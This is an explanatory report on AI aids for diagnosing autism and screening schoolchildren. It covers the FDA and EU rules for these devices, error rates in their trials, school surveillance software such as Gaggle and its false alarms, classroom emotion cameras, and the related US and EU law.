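The US rule for autism diagnosis aids began with Cognoa's application in November 2020. Cognoa used the De Novo route, which is for new types of device with low to moderate risk, and the FDA granted its request in June 2021. The resulting rule, published in the Federal Register (2022), makes these devices available only on prescription. A manufacturer has to:

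- measure sensitivity, specificity and predictive values against a reference diagnosis, under the expected conditions of use
- describe the algorithm in detail and assess cybersecurity risks
- show that the intended users can operate the device safely and correctly
- explain how it chose the cut-offs, and state that the device is not a stand-alone diagnostic.

Later devices of the same type can take an easier route, known as 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an authorised one. EarliPoint reached the market this way. The rule sets no minimum accuracy and does not require evidence that children receive a diagnosis sooner or do better afterwards.

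In the European Union, the 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before it goes on sale. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties, including some on data quality and human oversight, but these do not yet apply to medical devices. In Great Britain, manufacturers must follow the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 and register their products with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The British rules, which derive from older EU directives, have allowed the makers of some diagnostic software to certify it themselves.

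### Harms to children and families

Trials have measured how often the devices are wrong, but there is much less evidence about what happens to a child afterwards.

Missed diagnoses are the easiest harm to count. EarliPoint missed 64 of the 221 autistic toddlers in its main trial. Canvas Dx missed one of 122 autistic children and returned no result for 58 of them. A negative result could delay a diagnosis if parents or doctors then stopped looking for an explanation. These trials could not measure any such delay because they compared each result with a diagnosis made at about the same time.

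Wrong flags may lead to unsuitable treatment and delay recognition of the child's actual condition, and the FDA names both risks in its rule. All 15 children whom Canvas Dx wrongly flagged had another developmental or behavioural condition, so they may have needed help, though not necessarily the help that an autism diagnosis brings. In general screening, many wrongly flagged children would have no disorder. Their parents might worry for months while waiting for an assessment, but no one seems to have measured this for either device.

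Clinicians may also trust a result too much. The doctors in the primary care study agreed with all 42 definite results from Canvas Dx. Either the device was right every time or some of the doctors deferred to it, and it is not possible to tell which from the study. The Washington specialists reached a different diagnosis from the device in two of 22 cases, so they did not simply follow it. Researchers could test for over-trust directly by showing clinicians recorded cases with some deliberately wrong results and counting how often they accept the wrong ones.

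Nieto Ramírez and colleagues list data privacy and security among the ethical concerns about AI diagnosis, but there seem to be no published figures on leaks from these devices. A leak could do harm because home videos can show a child's face, bedroom and siblings. Canvas Dx also requires strangers to watch these videos. Cognoa's plan for updating the device allows retraining on real-world data, so information that parents supply for a diagnosis could help develop a commercial product. Children's pictures are hard to withdraw once other people have copied them, as the Kaggle photographs show.

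#### Stigma and the objections of autistic people

A diagnosis can lead other children to avoid the diagnosed child and teachers to expect less of them. It can also bring support, legal protection and an explanation that the child finds helpful. The device trials did not measure any of these effects, so they cannot show whether an earlier diagnosis helps or hurts a child socially.

Many autistic people regard autism as a difference that needs acceptance and practical support, and they object when researchers use terms such as "risk" and "early detection", which imply that it is a disease. Some fear that earlier diagnosis will lead to more therapy that teaches children to hide autistic behaviour. Others point out that a toddler cannot consent to a lasting record, and that researchers might later use the data for purposes autistic people oppose, such as preventing autistic children from being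 born.

In 2021, autistic people raised such objections to Spectrum 10K, a British project that planned to collect DNA from 10,000 autistic people. The organisers paused it after protests about its aims and the future use of the data. An AI company that collects children's videos faces similar questions about consent, although Spectrum 10K did not test a diagnostic model.

The objections about consent are strongest when every child is screened, because most of the families have not asked for an assessment, and weaker when parents are already seeking an explanation for their child's difficulties. The objections to the therapy apply in both cases, and improving the model's accuracy would not resolve them.

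### Waiting, treatment and outcomes

Long waits can also harm children. Megerian and colleagues report that US families may wait up to 18 months between a first screening and a specialist's diagnosis, and that about 27% of autistic children are still undiagnosed at age eight. At the Washington clinic, the wait for an autism assessment was more than a year. Sohl and colleagues cite a randomised trial suggesting that therapy works less well when it starts at 27 months instead of 18. If so, some children could benefit more from a somewhat less accurate assessment now than from an excellent one a year later.

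The primary care study is the most direct evidence that Canvas Dx might shorten the wait for a diagnosis. Children diagnosed with autism received their diagnosis an average of 39 days after joining the study, and half received it within 14 days. Typical waits at nearby specialist centres were 180 to 264 days. Families also travelled about 45 miles less to each appointment.

It is unclear how much of this was due to the device, because the study had no control group. Its seven doctors had already trained to diagnose autism with a 20-minute observation test and might have been just as quick without Canvas Dx. Three of them said the device saved time overall, two were unsure and two said it did not. The 39 days began when a family joined the study, so they may leave out some earlier waiting. Cognoa sponsored the study and paid for the devices.

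The benefit may be even smaller in the specialist clinic. One clinician there said the device confirmed the diagnosis but did not necessarily change the decision, and suggested it might be more useful to less specialised colleagues.

No randomised trial seems to have compared AI-assisted autism diagnosis with usual care and measured waiting times, treatment or children's later development. Nieto Ramírez and colleagues' review includes two randomised trials in which Carroll and colleagues tested computerised aids, one for diagnosing ADHD (2013) and one for spotting developmental delay (2014). But the review describes the ADHD aid as "machine learning or an expert system", so the aid may have followed rules written by people.

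A convincing trial would randomly assign clinics to use a device or not and follow every child, including those who received a wrong result or no result. It would also need to track the waiting list for specialists, because a device that diagnoses some children quickly can still send many others to specialists. In the screening example, a service that could assess 500 children a year would need more than three and a half years to see all 1,820 children the model flagged.

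## Use in schools

Clinics mostly see children whose parents have asked for help. A school can test every pupil, including those nobody is worried about, and often has no clinician to interpret the results. Schools have used AI in three main ways:

| | Questionnaire models | Cameras and wearables | Monitoring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What goes in** | Answers from teachers, parents or pupils | Faces, posture or brain signals in class | Emails, documents, chats and searches |
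| **What comes out** | A risk score for a disorder | An estimate of attention or emotion | An alert about self-harm, violence or bullying |
| **Who sees it** | School staff, sometimes parents | The teacher, sometimes parents | Administrators, sometimes parents or police |
| **What may follow** | A conversation or a referral | A reprimand or a change in teaching | Counselling, discipline or arrest |

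Only the questionnaire models are meant to detect a disorder. The others estimate what a pupil is feeling or planning, although staff may treat repeated results as signs of a disorder. Any given disorder affects only a minority of pupils, so false alarms are a bigger problem in schools than in clinics.

### Shorter questionnaires

*Accurate and efficient data-driven psychiatric assessment using machine learning* (2025) describes a tool that picks a small set of questions from a large pool and trains models to predict mental disorders and learning disabilities from the answers. The models performed better than existing assessments. Their performance did not differ significantly when the tool used only questionnaires free of commercial restrictions, which would help schools with little money.

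However, the data came from the Healthy Brain Network rather than from schools. The network studies people aged 5 to 21 in the New York area who have at least one behavioural concern. About two-thirds of them meet the criteria for a diagnosis, according to *Predicting individual cases of major adolescent psychiatric conditions with artificial intelligence*. The published performance is therefore an estimate for similar groups, not for an ordinary classroom.

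Shorter rating scales would save teachers a lot of work. In *Measurement Efficiency of a Teacher Rating Scale*, Casale, Herzog and Volpe (2023) analysed 139 teachers' ratings of 2,566 pupils on 35 items, an average of about 650 ratings per teacher. They aimed to shorten the scale using item response theory, an older statistical method that estimates how well each item measures milder or more severe problems. A machine-learning model would have to do better than this simpler method to be worth using.

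Many newer models predict questionnaire scores rather than diagnoses. *Machine learning-driven development of a stratified CES-D screening system* used nine questions from a 20-question depression scale to predict the total score. In four groups of Chinese children and adolescents, the largest with 133,904 members, the prediction accounted for 94% to 96% of the variation in the total. This shows that the short form can replace the long one, but not that either identifies depression correctly.

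A low cut-off can also make a problem look more common than it is. *Machine learning-based analysis and prediction of factors influencing mental health* trained models on 141,725 pupils in Jiangsu, China, and counted a score of 5 out of 21 on a standard questionnaire as anxiety. A pupil could reach that score by having five of the seven symptoms on "several days" in the past two weeks. Clinicians usually treat 5 as mild anxiety and use 10 as the cut-off for further assessment.

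*Behavioral and psychosocial indicators for depression and anxiety risk stratification* reports a more realistic test, though with college students. The researchers tried their model on 1,468 new students, 148 of whom were at risk of depression, and it achieved an AUC of 0.81. At the default threshold, the model found about 47 of the 148 and wrongly flagged about 51 other students. At a lower threshold, it would have found 117 and wrongly flagged about 410.

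Schools can limit the harm from false alarms by restricting who sees individual results. In the screening project described in *Cognitive, social, and mental health functions of refugee children*, teachers receive only anonymous results for the group. The school's welfare staff can see a named child's results if the parents consent.

### Measuring attention and emotion in class

Camera systems process video much as the autism tools do, but they usually learn from an observer's impression of each person. DAiSEE, a public dataset for training attention detectors, contains 9,068 ten-second clips of 112 adults watching videos. Online workers judged how engaged, bored, confused or frustrated each person looked. A model trained on these labels learns to predict who would look attentive to a stranger, so it could misjudge a pupil who stares out of the window while working out a sum, or one who faces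 the teacher while daydreaming.

Emotions are also hard to infer from faces. In their research review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that people express the same emotion in different ways and that similar expressions can accompany different emotions. Autistic pupils' expressions may fit the usual categories even less well.

Two Chinese schools became well-known examples of this technology. In 2018 a secondary school in Hangzhou used cameras that scanned pupils' faces every 30 seconds and sorted their expressions into types such as happy and angry. In 2019 pupils at a primary school in Jinhua wore headbands that estimated attention from electrical signals on the scalp. The teacher received the results, and a coloured light on each headband showed them to the whole class. The Jinhua school stopped using the headbands after public criticism.

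Neither system was meant to diagnose a disorder, but a term of low attention scores could lead a teacher to suspect ADHD. No studies seem to compare such scores with clinical diagnoses of the same pupils. Evidence from real classrooms is also limited for autism. Sánchez Amate and Luque de la Rosa (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for autism spectrum disorder*, reviewed 18 studies and found that those on education and communication support had small samples, short follow-up and little testing in real schools.

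### Software that reads pupils' writing

Monitoring software is much more common. About nine in ten US teachers said their school tracked pupils' online activity in 2021–22, according to *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents’ Social Media Activity*. The software usually works like this:

1. The school district gives a company access to pupils' accounts or installs software on school devices.
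2. The software scans emails, documents, chats and searches for worrying words or patterns.
3. At some companies, an employee checks what the software has flagged.
4. School staff receive an alert with the pupil's name and the flagged text.

O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 companies that sell such services to US schools:

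- Twelve monitor pupils around the clock, including outside school.
- Ten say they use AI to flag activity. The other four do not explain how their automatic alerts work.
- Six have staff who review the alerts.
- Four give individual pupils a "wellness" or "risk" score.
- Two, Gaggle and Netsweeper, say they contact the police after hours when they consider it necessary.

Company websites are an imperfect source. O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle among the companies without human reviewers, but Lawrence Public Schools, a Kansas district that used Gaggle, says trained safety experts help review pupils' activity. O'Daffer and colleagues also note that pupils who have only a school device are probably monitored more heavily than those with their own, which puts poorer families at a disadvantage.

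#### False alarms

Companies rarely publish their false-alarm rates. The best public figures come from Lawrence, where the Associated Press obtained the district's data through a records request. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months and that school officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. Gaggle also flagged a student for the words "mental health" in a friend's college essay that the student was editing.

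Officials therefore seemed to consider about a third of the alerts worth attention. That might be acceptable if a counsellor quietly checked each one, but the superintendent acknowledged soon after the launch that staff had too little training and were overwhelmed, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. The district later changed the settings to reduce false alarms.

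*Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* (Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) puts the accuracy of severe self-harm alerts from Bark, another monitoring company, above 95%. If this means that over 95% of the alerts were correct, Bark did far better than Gaggle did in Lawrence. But the figure may instead mean that the model classified over 95% of all messages correctly, which would not be very informative because almost all messages are harmless.

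The study compared 227 pupils who had a severe alert with 1,135 pupils from the same schools who did not. Pupils whose earlier activity had triggered at least five other types of alert, such as cyberbullying, violence or depression, had odds of a severe alert about 79 times as high as pupils with none (95% confidence interval 34 to 180).

However, Bark's software produced both the earlier alerts and the outcome. A pupil who writes openly on a school account is more likely to trigger every kind of alert than one who uses a private phone. Trained reviewers checked the severe alerts, but the study did not confirm suicide attempts from medical records. Some of the researchers worked for Bark.

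According to an essay in Time by researchers who studied these programs, no studies have measured how many at-risk pupils the software misses, and schools' responses and the outcomes for pupils are also undocumented.

#### What happens after an alert

An alert can lead to punishment instead of help. In 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke about killing Mexicans in a chat with friends on her school account. Gaggle flagged it, and the police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and did not let her parents speak to her until the next day. A court later put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required her to have a psychological evaluation. Gaggle's chief executive told the AP that the school had not used the software as intended and should have treated the joke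 as a "teachable moment". Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, which gives staff less discretion to respond that way.

Alerts can also lead to compulsory psychiatric assessment. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of these hospitalisations may have prevented a suicide, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told the AP that many children remember such examinations as traumatic. The figures do not show how often treatment followed.

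Lawrence officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 pupils' lives between 2018 and 2023, but the digital rights group EFF objects that the company designed the measure itself. No independent study has shown that monitoring reduces suicide or violence, The Independent reports. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote a report on these programs for the research organisation RAND, told the paper that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention where there are too few counsellors.

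A program can check with the pupil before it alerts the school. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a chatbot that responds to a worrying message by asking whether it has understood correctly. If the pupil says no, a company clinician reviews the chat within 24 hours. If the pupil confirms a serious problem, the chatbot asks how severe it is, gives a crisis line number, helps the pupil make a safety plan and notifies school staff. This should prevent some false alarms, but a frightened pupil may deny a real problem, and the clinician's review could come too late.

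### The case for screening everyone

Schools routinely check pupils' reading, sight and hearing, but check less often for social and emotional difficulties, according to *From Data to Decision Making* (2026). Supporters of universal screening argue that teachers notice pupils who disrupt lessons but may overlook those who are quietly depressed or inattentive.

*Feasibility of School-Based Identification of Children and Adolescents* includes a study of 1,323 pupils in grades 9 to 11. The researchers classed pupils as high-risk if they had many absences and low grades, or if a teacher nominated them. A questionnaire then indicated a risk of suicide in 34% of the 930 high-risk pupils and 18% of the 393 others. If the high-risk group made up a quarter of a school, giving the questionnaire only to that group would miss about 60% of the pupils who would screen positive, although a positive result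 is not a diagnosis.

Referral is also uneven. In US states where children must turn five by 1 September to start kindergarten, those born in August are the youngest in their class. Layton, Barnett and colleagues found in *Attention Deficit–Hyperactivity Disorder and Month of School Enrollment* (2018) that 85 per 10,000 August-born children had an ADHD diagnosis, compared with 64 per 10,000 born in September. Adults were probably mistaking some of the younger children's immaturity for ADHD.

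The evidence on race is harder to interpret. Federal figures show that Black pupils are more likely than others to be in special education for emotional disturbance or intellectual disability. But in *Minorities Are Disproportionately Underrepresented in Special Education* (2015), Morgan, Farkas and colleagues found that children from minority groups were less likely to be identified than white children with similar achievement, behaviour and family backgrounds. Both findings can be true if Black children more often face conditions that cause difficulties, and schools also overlook some who need help. Adjusting for achievement has a drawback, though, because low test scores may reflect worse teaching.

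Universal screening would not automatically make identification fairer. A teacher who compares an August-born child with older classmates may still mistake immaturity for a disorder when filling in a questionnaire, and a model trained on past special-education decisions would learn the schools' existing biases. Results also depend on who fills in the questionnaire. *Predictive validity of preschool screening tools for language and behavioural difficulties* covers a study of 568 kindergarten children in which a short parent questionnaire, at one cut-off, identified only 15% of the children whom a teacher questionnaire rated as at risk.

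The staff time needed for follow-up also limits use in schools. *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk* reports that emotional screening is rare in schools partly because of the burden on staff. If the college depression model performed equally well in a school of 1,000 pupils, 10% of them at risk, the lower threshold would flag about 360 pupils. A half-hour conversation with each would take about 180 hours in total. The stricter threshold would flag about 67 pupils but miss two-thirds of those at risk.

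There is thus good evidence that referral misses pupils, but much less evidence that AI screening gets them help. No randomised trial seems to have assigned schools to either AI screening or their usual practice and compared how many pupils received treatment.

### European law

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, and the sale of systems for that purpose. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons.

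The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 interpret the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or heart rate. A school therefore may not use cameras to infer pupils' interest or attention, but software that infers a pupil's mood from an essay falls outside the ban. The guidelines also interpret the medical exception narrowly, so a system for detecting burnout or depression in schools, for example, remains illegal.

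Systems outside the ban can still be "high-risk", in which case they must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include emotion recognition where it is legal and several uses in education, such as deciding what level of education a person should receive. A model that helped decide whether a pupil went to a special school would probably be high-risk.

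These duties do not apply yet. An amendment moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Some other high-risk systems have until 2028.

### US law

The United States seems to have no federal ban on inferring emotions in schools. Four older laws cover parts of the process:

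- **The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)** gives parents the right to see their child's education records and ask for corrections. Schools generally need written consent to share these records, but they can share them without it with contractors doing the school's work, with a school the pupil is moving to, and with others in an emergency.
- **The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment** requires written parental consent before a federally funded programme can make a pupil take a survey that reveals mental or psychological problems. For other surveys on such topics, schools must notify parents and let them opt out.
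- **The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA)** requires states to find children who may need special education. Schools need parental consent for a first evaluation and may not base the decision on a single test.
- **Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act** bars disability discrimination in federally funded schools. It can also protect a pupil whom a school wrongly regards as disabled.

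FERPA's exceptions allow a school to send an alert in a pupil's education record to the pupil's new school, even if the alert was a false alarm. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally does not cover such records.

Consent is also weaker than in a clinic. Sumner and colleagues say schools must have parents' permission to use Bark. But according to District Administration, monitoring programs generally include pupils automatically unless they or their parents opt out. Families who do not know about the software cannot opt out, and pupils may find it hard to refuse when they need the monitored account for schoolwork.

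Under IDEA, a school must decide whether a pupil's disability caused them to break its rules before it can remove them for more than ten school days for doing so. A pupil without a diagnosis has this protection only if the school already had reason to suspect a disability, for example because a parent had raised concerns in writing or a teacher had reported a pattern of behaviour to a supervisor. The law does not list software alerts among these reasons, so a school could receive repeated alerts about a pupil's distress and still argue that it had no reason to suspect a disability.

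A court may soon consider whether this kind of monitoring is constitutional. In August 2025, nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district. According to the Lawrence Journal-World, they allege that the district searches all pupils' work without suspicion of wrongdoing, and that this violates their privacy and press freedom. The district has since replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, without announcing the change. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that a judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees because it had delayed releasing public records. A jury trial on the main claims is due in January 2027.
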